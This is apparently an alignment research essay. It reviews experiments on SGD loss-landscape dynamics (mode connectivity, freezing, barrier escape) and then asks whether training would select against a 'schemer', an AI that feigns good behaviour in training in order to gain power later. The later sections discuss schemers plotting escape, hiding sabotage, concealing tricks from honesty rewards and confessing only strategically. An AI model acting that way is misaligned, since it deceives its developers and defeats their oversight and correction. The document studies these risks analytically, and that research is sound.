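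Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, asked whether barriers explain why training slows down. In glasses and similar materials, the energy falls more and more slowly after sudden cooling, and the time a system needs to move a given distance grows with its age. They found the same ageing in neural networks while the loss was falling. But a network with 10,000 hidden units slowed down in the same way, although theory suggests that such a wide network has no barriers. They attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

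Once the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped. The weights kept moving at a rate roughly proportional to the strength of the noise, as they would if they were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape. A network with only ten hidden units behaved more like a glass, and its loss levelled off well above zero. The wide networks evidently reached low loss without crossing high barriers, but barriers may still separate the different places where they could have ended up.

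### Copying a run partway through

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when a training run settles into one basin. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different random order of the data. They then measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies' weights, and counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rose less than two percentage points above the average of the two ends.

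| Network | Task | Earliest split with connected copies | Share of training | First cut in learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Start | 0% | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | Step 32,000 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | Step 32,000 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | Gradual decay |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | Epoch 30 |

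When the copies of the four larger networks split at the start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. For test images, the table gives the earliest split after which this no longer happened. On training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any split tried.

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave some copies a full-length training run with the learning rate schedule restarted. The results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 hardly changed. The drop in noise as the learning rate falls cannot explain the early settling either, because the ResNet-20 copies trained for another 30,000 steps at the full learning rate after step 2,000, with different minibatch noise, and still ended in the same linearly connected region.

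The experiment compares the copies with each other, so it would not detect a move that both made together. It could also miss rare crossings, because each result averages nine pairs of networks. If one run in twenty crossed a barrier, nine runs would include no crossing about 63% of the time. A two-point margin in error can also hide a loss barrier many times larger than the noise strength.

### What a tiny perturbation decides

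In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in noise by training both copies on the same minibatches in the same order. One copy received a single small perturbation when they separated. At the start of training, a perturbation 0.01% the size of the initial weights, or a change to a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished ResNet-20 networks. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a perturbation about 10% the size of the initial weights produced any barrier.

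Reordering the units of one network did not lower these barriers, so the copies were probably not just rearranged versions of each other. Their internal representations also differed more when the perturbation was earlier or larger. Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and slower learning-rate warmup made training more stable but did not remove the initial sensitivity.

In these early separations, the two copies start on opposite sides of a dividing line high up in the loss landscape, and ordinary descent takes them to different places. They are therefore not escapes of the kind that Kramers' formula describes. When a change to one weight decides the outcome, the final loss gap doesn't affect it, because the change is unrelated to which of the two final networks will have the lower loss.

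Pretrained networks are much less sensitive to perturbations than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining does not always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the highest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. In both models, earlier and larger perturbations produced higher barriers. Fine-tuning can therefore have its own early period in which small differences determine the final basin.

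### Measuring the freezing time

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to follow one run from basin to basin. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with SGD, saved checkpoints, and continued training from each one with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise. Each continued run therefore descended into the basin that the SGD run occupied at that checkpoint.

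To tell whether two branches had reached the same basin, they compared the test images that the final networks got wrong. The overlap is the number of images both networks get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If each makes 200 errors and they share 150, the overlap is 150/250, or 0.6. It does not depend on how the units are ordered. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint after which every pair of later branches has a high overlap.

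Branches from early checkpoints ended in different places, while branches from later ones made increasingly similar errors. With later starting checkpoints, the endpoints were flatter and had lower test loss, until both measures levelled off around the freezing time. Averages over 20 runs showed the same pattern. In most settings, the run froze by the time the model first classified every training image correctly.

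Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment at learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting, all from the same initial weights. In units of training time, freezing came later when the ratio of learning rate to batch size was higher, which makes the noise stronger. With stronger noise, the final networks were also farther apart and, on average, in flatter parts of the loss surface.

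Overlap in test errors is only indirect evidence of a shared basin. Copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same mistakes even when a barrier separates them, and networks joined by a low-loss path can make different mistakes. A run that drifted steadily down one long valley could therefore produce the same pattern of overlap as a run that jumped between several. Measuring the loss along a straight line between the branches would help to distinguish these cases.

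Even when a run really does change basins, it may not have climbed over a barrier. An early checkpoint has high loss, where the basins lie close together, so a slight sideways push can move it from one to another. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues show that a very slight push can be enough. The freezing time is good evidence that the outcome stops changing partway through training, but it does not show that runs repeatedly escaped from the bottoms of basins before then.

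### A model of two separating valleys

Yang and colleagues explain freezing with a two-parameter loss. One parameter represents progress through training, and the other is the position across a trough that splits into two valleys, one flatter than the other, with a ridge between them. As training proceeds, the valley floors move away from the ridge, the barrier grows and both valleys flatten. The noise is proportional to the curvature, so it weakens as they flatten.

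Let $w$ be the distance from the ridge to a valley floor and $H$ the curvature of that valley. The noise strength is $D=\nu H$, where $\nu$ equals $\eta/2B$ if the noise covariance is $H/B$. Each valley is a parabola all the way up to the ridge, so the barrier height is $\tfrac12Hw^2$ and

$$\frac{\Delta L}{D}=\frac{w^2}{2\nu}.$$

The noise is again proportional to curvature, so the exponent depends only on the valley's width. The two valleys are equally deep, so the flatter one is wider and therefore harder to leave.

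For a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50, $\nu$ is 0.0005. The table covers two valleys whose distances from the ridge stay in the ratio 4 to 3. The odds omit a modest constant factor.

| Distance to the flatter and sharper floors | Exponent for leaving the flatter valley | Exponent for leaving the sharper valley | Long-run odds for the flatter valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.03 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2 to 1 |
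| 0.08 and 0.06 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.16 and 0.12 | 25.6 | 14.4 | 73,000 to 1 |

In the first row, runs cross easily but only slightly favour the flatter valley. In the last row, the long-run odds overwhelmingly favour the flatter valley, but crossings are too rare for runs to reach those odds. The final odds are therefore close to the long-run odds when crossings stopped. If they stopped around the second row, about 16 in 17 runs would end in the flatter valley.

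Stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley at any given stage, because doubling $\nu$ halves both exponents. But it also keeps runs crossing until the valleys are farther apart, by which time the exponents have recovered. Yang and colleagues find that this delay in settling slightly outweighs the weaker preference. In their approximation, the final odds in favor of the flatter valley grow as $\nu^{(\gamma-1)/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the curvature of the sharper valley divided by that of the flatter one. In the example, $\gamma$ is 16/9, so noise ten times stronger multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

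The model was simulated 2,000 times at each setting, with half the runs starting in each valley. With higher learning rates or stronger noise, the last crossing between valleys came later and more runs ended in the flatter valley. Both valleys were stable, so these results did not depend on instability at the sharper minimum.

The two valleys in the model are equally deep at every stage, so it demonstrates selection by flatness but cannot demonstrate selection by loss. To add a loss gap, suppose the sharper valley in the second row is lower than the flatter one by 1% of the barrier height. Raising the flatter valley's floor by that amount reduces its exponent from 6.4 to 6.34, and the odds in its favour fall from 16.4 to 15.4. The odds would be even if the gap were 44% of the barrier height. If the valleys had equal curvature and an exponent of 3.6, a 1% gap would favour the lower one by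 only 1.04 to 1.

The loss gap between two solutions also has to appear before the run stops crossing between them. If they have the same loss at that point, a gap that appears later can't affect which one the run ends in.

### Crossings as the learning rate falls

In the two-valley model, the floors eventually stop moving apart, so strong enough noise would keep runs crossing indefinitely. Most real training schedules prevent this by lowering the learning rate, which can end crossings even if the landscape does not change.

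The expected number of escapes is the escape rate added up over training time, $N=\int r\,dt$, and the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-N}$. Let $K$ be the barrier height divided by the initial noise strength, and let $u$ be the learning rate as a fraction of its initial value. Since $D$ is proportional to the learning rate, the exponent becomes $K/u$. Each step also covers only $u$ times as much training time. If $s$ is the fraction of steps completed, then

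$$\frac{N}{N_{\text{constant}}}=\int_0^1 u(s)\,e^{-K\left(1/u(s)-1\right)}\,ds .$$

Take the earlier million-step example, but with a barrier of 0.01, which is ten times the initial noise strength, so $K$ is 10.

| Learning rate schedule | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.72 | 51% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 0.12 | 11% |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.06 | 5.5% |

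Cosine decay leaves more chance of escape than linear decay because it lowers the learning rate more slowly at first. Half of the expected escapes come in the first 5% of the run under linear decay and in the first 9% under cosine decay. A sudden tenfold cut in the learning rate raises an exponent of 5 to 50, which makes escape $e^{45}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$, times slower.

Decay has a much smaller effect on the highest barrier a run is likely to cross. In the example, linear decay lowers this limit from 9.7 to about 7.3 times the initial noise strength. Decay mainly changes when crossings happen, with almost all of them now occurring while the learning rate is near its peak.

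Lower noise also raises the long-run probability of being in the basin with the lower minimum, but this can affect where a run ends up only while the run still crosses the barrier. Once crossings stop, reducing the noise further brings the run closer to the bottom of its current basin without making it more likely to be in the lower one. Raising the learning rate again would restore the earlier escape rate, unless the barrier had grown or the noise had weakened for other reasons.

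### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

A language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one area, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model that behaved badly only in that area would also fit the training examples. This raises the question of why training usually finds the general solution instead of the narrow one.

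Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a general solution with a narrow one in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They obtained the narrow solution by penalising changes to the model's behaviour in other areas. The general solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbations. SGD may favour it because its loss is lower, because it is flatter, as its robustness suggests, or because it is easier to reach from the original model. All three explanations predict that training will end in the general solution, so the comparison does not show that SGD visited both solutions and settled in the better one.

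*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None produced a model with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. If a narrow solution with equally low loss existed nearby, one might expect the repeated increases in noise to have occasionally moved training into it. But the tests covered only one model and one training subject, and a high barrier would have kept every schedule from reaching such a solution.

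A more direct test is to start from the narrow solution, remove the penalty and continue training. Let $F$ be the loss on the harmful examples and $\lambda P$ the penalty. At a minimum of their sum, the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla F=-\lambda\nabla P .$$

Unless the gradients of $F$ and the penalty are both zero at the narrow solution, it is not a minimum of $F$ alone, so removing the penalty makes the model move downhill even without noise. If the model reaches the general solution this way, no barrier separated the two solutions, and only the penalty was holding the model in place. If it stops at another narrow solution with a higher loss than the general one, those two solutions probably lie in different basins, and the escape formulas apply.

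Models can also move between good and bad behaviour when the training data change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few harmless examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. With lengths equalised, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment as the data alternated. Each change of data changes the loss landscape, so a model can lower its loss while moving in either direction. The cycles are evidence that neither behaviour is permanent under new data, but they do not measure how long SGD would take to move between two basins of the same loss.

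## Would training select against a schemer with slightly higher loss?

A schemer is an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Its goal could be almost anything that power would help it achieve. It behaves well for now because its developers might otherwise modify it or shut it down. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) borrows Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. All the candidates give good answers at the interview, but some sincerely want to help, some only want to please, and the schemers want the company for their own purposes.

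If a schemer and an honest model behave alike in training, only the extra computation that scheming takes can make their rewards differ. According to the speed argument, this extra computation is enough for training to favour the honest model.

### What scheming costs

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out the argument. A schemer has to reason from its real goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It also has to keep checking for a good moment to escape or seize power, without falling for its developers' traps. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to plan and hide the sabotage. A model that simply wants to do the task can use that computation on the task instead.

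For a rough estimate, Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 computations in sequence on each input. If the decision to play along takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith calls this calculation hazy, since a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work or remember its conclusion from earlier. Other influences, such as when the developers happen to stop training, could also outweigh a difference of that size.

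The escape formulas require a loss gap, not a share of computation. For a rough conversion, suppose that loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a typical exponent for language models. Losing 0.1% of the compute then raises a loss of 2 by

$$0.05\times0.001\times2=0.0001 .$$

This is a tenth of the noise strength in the earlier million-step example, where $D$ was 0.001. The conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the exponent describes the total compute of a training run, whereas scheming uses steps inside the finished network.

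Scheming is more likely to matter in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat actions that earn reward. The loss is then the negative of the average reward, and the model's random choices add to the gradient noise. None of the escape-time experiments described earlier used this kind of training, so applying the formulas to it is an extrapolation.

SGD might also favour fast computations even when speed doesn't affect the reward. Carlsmith treats this as separate from the possibility that extra reasoning lowers the reward. In the comments on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), one reader argued that slowness can count against a model only by lowering its reward. The reply was that a transformer's depth strictly limits how many computations it can do in sequence, and that details of SGD might favour shorter computations. Such a bias would not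 show up as a loss gap, so the barrier objection below applies to it only in part.

Developers could widen the loss gap by penalizing computation. If a model is penalized for the length of its written reasoning, fifty unnecessary words in an answer of 5,000 make up 1% of the length penalized. Hubinger agrees that favoring speed counts against schemers but doubts that developers can rely on it. Developers build larger models because extra computation helps, and in one set of translation experiments the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data. A length penalty also applies only to the reasoning that the model writes down.

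### Finished models and the paths to them

There are two ways to predict which model training will produce. The first compares the possible final models and assumes that enough training will reach whichever is best by SGD's criteria. The second follows the path of training, since what the network learns first can have a lasting influence.

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, another part of the 2023 report, Carlsmith describes how a direct comparison between models could decide which one training produces. Training might first build a model with long-term ambitions, then turn it into one that seeks only the reward of the current episode (a single training task), because that model is faster. It might also turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, if schemers have simpler goals. Either change requires a route between the two models, and Carlsmith suggests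 that a space with enough dimensions might provide one.

Hubinger calls the corresponding worlds low and high path dependence. With low path dependence, similar training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happened early on, while with high path dependence they can end in very different models. The evidence in 2022 was mixed. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data generalised differently, but networks that grokked arithmetic all eventually learned the exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

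The answer may depend on which property of the network is considered. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) trained networks on three small tasks, once with steady learning and once with grokking. The networks learned the same features both ways but encoded them differently.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes high path dependence as a landscape of valleys. After a small push, further training returns the model to the middle of its valley, but a large enough push sends it over a ridge to the other side, where it stays. The paper lists an abundance of low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions as one possible cause of low path dependence. But SGD follows such a path only if the gradient or the noise carries it along, and narrowing valleys may prevent that.

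Low path dependence would not necessarily support the speed argument either. Part of Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence is a result by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. Random draws are more likely to land on solutions that occupy a large volume of parameter space. If the same is true of SGD, its runs reach similar solutions because those solutions occupy a large volume, and a loss gap of 0.0001 between two good solutions has almost no effect on which one SGD finds.

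### The barrier objection

The speed argument can fail even if scheming does raise the loss. The objection has three premises:

1. The schemer and the non-schemer lie in different loss basins.
2. Minibatch noise cannot carry a run from one basin to the other in the time available.
3. The run settled into its basin before the loss gap could influence which one it entered.

If all of these are true, the gap has no effect, because SGD never compares the two minima.

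The available evidence is indirect. A direct test would need two models trained on the same data, one scheming and one not, and a search for the lowest-loss path between them.

### Whether a barrier separates the two

The clusters of fine-tuned BERT copies suggest that a barrier can separate different strategies, but curved paths of low loss connect many networks that behave differently. Such a path may well connect a schemer and a non-schemer, because the two behave almost identically in training and a mixture of them could behave that way too.

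The earlier model with two interchangeable cues shows how this might work. Let one chain of three weights produce good training behaviour directly, and let another produce it by way of scheming. Write $s$ for the share of the behaviour that comes from the scheming chain. Every mixture fits the data, so only two terms depend on $s$: the penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights and the cost $g$ of the extra reasoning. Relative to a pure non-schemer, the loss is

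$$L(s)=3\lambda\left[s^{2/3}+(1-s)^{2/3}-1\right]+g\,s .$$

With $\lambda=0.00025$, as before, and $g=0.0001$, the pure schemer has a loss 0.0001 above that of the pure non-schemer, and the loss peaks between them at $s=0.62$. The barrier is about 0.00015 for a run leaving the schemer. Without the weight penalty, the loss would fall steadily from the schemer to the non-schemer, and gradient descent could follow it down.

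As before, a run at the pure end cannot cross even a barrier this low, because neither the gradient nor the noise acts on the unused chain.

A model that mixes the two is much easier to change. Gradient descent gradually removes scheming if it supplies less than 62% of the behaviour, and removes the direct chain if scheming supplies more. If scheming added no loss, the dividing line would be at 50%. Even a very small loss gap can therefore decide the outcome for a model near the middle. The gap acts through the local slope of the loss, without any comparison of the two minima.

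Carlsmith and Hubinger give different accounts of where a real model would start. Carlsmith points out that a network trained before it understands its own situation may be a messy collection of habits aimed at its immediate task. Most of its behaviour would then already come from pursuing the task directly when scheming first became possible, which puts the model on the non-schemer's side. In Hubinger's account, those early habits are still flawed, and a model that starts to scheme immediately uses everything it knows about the training process. Scheming would then lower the loss at first, so the loss would slope down towards the schemer. The schemer's speed disadvantage matters only later, when compared with a non-schemer that has become equally good at the task.

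### Trimming without a crossing

The extra reasoning might also disappear without the model crossing a loss barrier. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a schemer needs some computation that tells it to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If seeking reward always serves that goal during training, the circuitry for checking may degrade. The model would then seek reward, or deployment, for its own sake, which may still be dangerous but is no longer scheming.

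Weight decay alone could shrink circuitry that training never uses. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, common settings for language models, unused weights lose 0.003% of their size at each step, leaving 5% after 100,000 steps. Grokking supports the idea, since weight decay can apparently reshape a network without gradient noise, long after the network has fitted its training data.

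But a schemer might have little circuitry of this kind. Hubinger argues that a model can scheme using the planning ability it already has for other tasks, which training maintains. The only part specific to scheming might be a long-term goal. The check for a chance to escape also runs during training and returns "not yet", so weight decay would meet some resistance if the model's behaviour had come to depend on that answer.

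Trimming can also reduce the computation that scheming needs instead of removing it. Carlsmith notes that a model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training rather than derive it each time. This might close most of the loss gap without changing the goal, although SGD might then discard the goal and keep the stored conclusion. Similarly, when developers catch a schemer misbehaving and train against it, Hubinger expects the model mostly to become more cautious, because that is a smaller change than replacing its goal.

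The argument that the two models share a basin is strongest when their goals are similar. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) compares a model that wants reward in the current episode with one that wants reward for every copy of itself, which is in effect a schemer. The two may differ only in what the model counts as itself, so a small change in the weights could turn one into the other. Drift could go in either direction, because a slight shift in the goal barely changes what the model does. Among reward-seeking models in the near future, the post gives 55% to the first kind, 25% to models that want reward beyond the episode and protect this goal by hiding it, and 20% to models that want it but do not hide it. These are personal estimates. Even if the two models are close together in weight space, there can still be a barrier between them.

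The same post describes a case where the gap would be much larger than the one caused by slower reasoning. After a task, a model earns a separate reward for honestly reporting how it did the work. A model that cares about later episodes might conceal a trick it hopes to use again, and lose reward now. Training then acts directly on that behaviour. But if the model learns to confess for strategic reasons, the gap shrinks again to the loss added by the strategic reasoning.

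An experiment could test whether training removes scheming by descending a slope in the loss or by crossing a barrier. Researchers could deliberately train a model to scheme, then continue ordinary training with very large batches, which have little gradient noise. If the scheming disappeared as quickly as it does with small batches, training probably removed it by descending a slope.

### What a crossing would achieve

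If there is instead a barrier and the noise is strong enough to cross it, the gap of 0.0001 would have its full effect. But with $D=0.001$ and basins of equal curvature, the long-run odds against the schemer would be only $e^{0.1}$, or 1.1 to 1. Odds of ten to one would require $D$ of about 0.00004. At that strength, a million-step run could cross barriers of up to roughly 0.0004, so the speed argument would work through crossings only if the barrier were that low.

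The best paths between separately trained GPT-2 models put the loss barrier at 0.01 to 0.06 at most, and the barrier could be much lower between two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. So the evidence does not show that noise cannot cross it. But crossing would do little to select against the schemer, because noise strong enough to cross a barrier of 0.01 would make a loss gap of 0.0001 almost irrelevant.

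Curvature could easily matter more than the loss gap. When the noise is proportional to the curvature and the barrier is 0.01, a 1% difference in curvature cancels a loss gap of 0.0001. Nobody has measured whether schemers lie in flatter or sharper basins. A schemer's long chain of reasoning has more parts that a small change in the weights could break, which suggests a sharper basin. But its performance barely depends on its ultimate goal, so that goal could vary over a wide, flat region.

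A reader of the Redwood Research blog raised this last possibility. Once a model consistently fakes good behaviour, training selects only for a goal that leads it to fake, and noise or regularisation could change the goal in other ways. The model could then drift from one goal to another while still scheming, without meeting a loss barrier.

The counting argument for scheming also makes more sense in terms of volume. It holds that training is more likely to find a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal and replies that 100 steps of gradient descent are enough to overcome this ratio if each step can halve the possibilities. That reply does not apply to two basins once the odds of being in each have reached their long-run values, because further steps no longer change those odds. If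 the ratio of volumes were $2^{100}$, balancing it would take a loss gap of $69D$, or about 0.07 in the example. Carlsmith made up the ratio for illustration, and a count of goals is not a volume in parameter space, so this calculation is not evidence about how likely schemers are. It does show that a loss gap of 0.0001 could offset very little of a large difference in volume.

### Whether the run settles first

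If language models settled as early as the image classifiers did, many of their features would be fixed long before the end of pretraining. But a model can't scheme until it understands that it is in training, and it may not understand this until late. Before then, there is no schemer for training to select against because of its higher loss.

Fine-tuning may therefore determine whether the model becomes a schemer, and it starts from a single pretrained model. That model lies in one basin of the pretraining loss, but the fine-tuning loss is different and can have several basins nearby. The BERT clusters formed this way. A shared starting point makes it more likely, but not certain, that gradient descent can move from the schemer to the lower-loss model without crossing a barrier.

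Suppose that removing the extra reasoning means moving the weights a distance of 1 along a slope of 0.0001. Gradient descent covers this distance in 10,000 units of training time, or a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If the noise in that direction has strength 0.001, it moves the run a typical distance of $\sqrt{2\times0.001\times10{,}000}\approx4.5$ over the same period, much farther than the slope does. Noise tends to be weak in flat directions, though. If it were a thousand times weaker, the random movement would be only 0.14, much less than the movement due to the slope. A run that settled after 3% of its steps, as ResNet-20 did, would have moved only 0.03 down the slope by then.

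The slope may be steeper early in training. Carlsmith suggests that extra reasoning hurts a weak model more because it has less capacity to spare. If a model can do only 1,000 computations in sequence, ten of them are 1% of the total instead of 0.1%, and the rough conversion gives a gap ten times larger. But a model that weak may be unable to scheme.

Reinforcement learning can lock in a behaviour even when there is no barrier in the loss. In an example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, developers catch a model cheating on a task early in training and penalise it. The model stops trying to cheat, so it never discovers a subtler version of the trick that would earn more reward. If the chance of trying that version is one in a billion per attempt, the chance of trying it at least once in ten million attempts is only about 1%. Scheming could persist in the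 same way if the model never happened to act without first reasoning about its long-term goal. But written reasoning varies a lot between attempts, so a model that schemes in writing would probably skip that reasoning occasionally, and training could reward it for doing so.

### A barrier protects a non-schemer too

If the barrier is 0.03 for a run leaving the schemer's basin, it is 0.0301 for a run leaving the lower-loss basin. Either crossing is about as unlikely as in the earlier million-step example, so the fraction of runs in the schemer's basin at the end will be the same as the fraction that entered it early on.

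Suppose that fraction is 10%. If the barrier stops runs from crossing, the fraction stays at 10%. If runs could cross freely, the long-run odds of 1.1 to 1 would raise it to about 48%, assuming equal curvature. A barrier can therefore keep schemers rare as well as keep them in place. The objection removes one reason to expect training to get rid of schemers, but gives no reason to expect training to create them.

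Carlsmith uses a similar obstacle as an argument against scheming. In an example of Hubinger's, SGD deletes the time limit from a model's goal, changing it from getting gold coins in the current episode to getting them forever. SGD has to make this change in small steps that each improve the reward, and it is unclear that half-deleting the limit would bring any benefit. Hubinger also describes the aligned models as stable once formed, because no change of goal would improve their performance.

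The main question is then how often early training leads to a schemer, and we can't answer it by studying loss barriers. Carlsmith worries that, because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be close to whatever goal a half-trained model has. But goals tied to the task may be even closer, because training has been pushing the model towards them from the start.

If runs do settle into a basin, developers would have more reason to check a model partway through training, before it is capable enough to deceive them. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that when path dependence is high, the results of such checks, and any corrections based on them, are more likely to hold for the finished model. This protection lasts only while the loss landscape stays the same, and each later stage of training with new data or rewards can move or remove the barrier.
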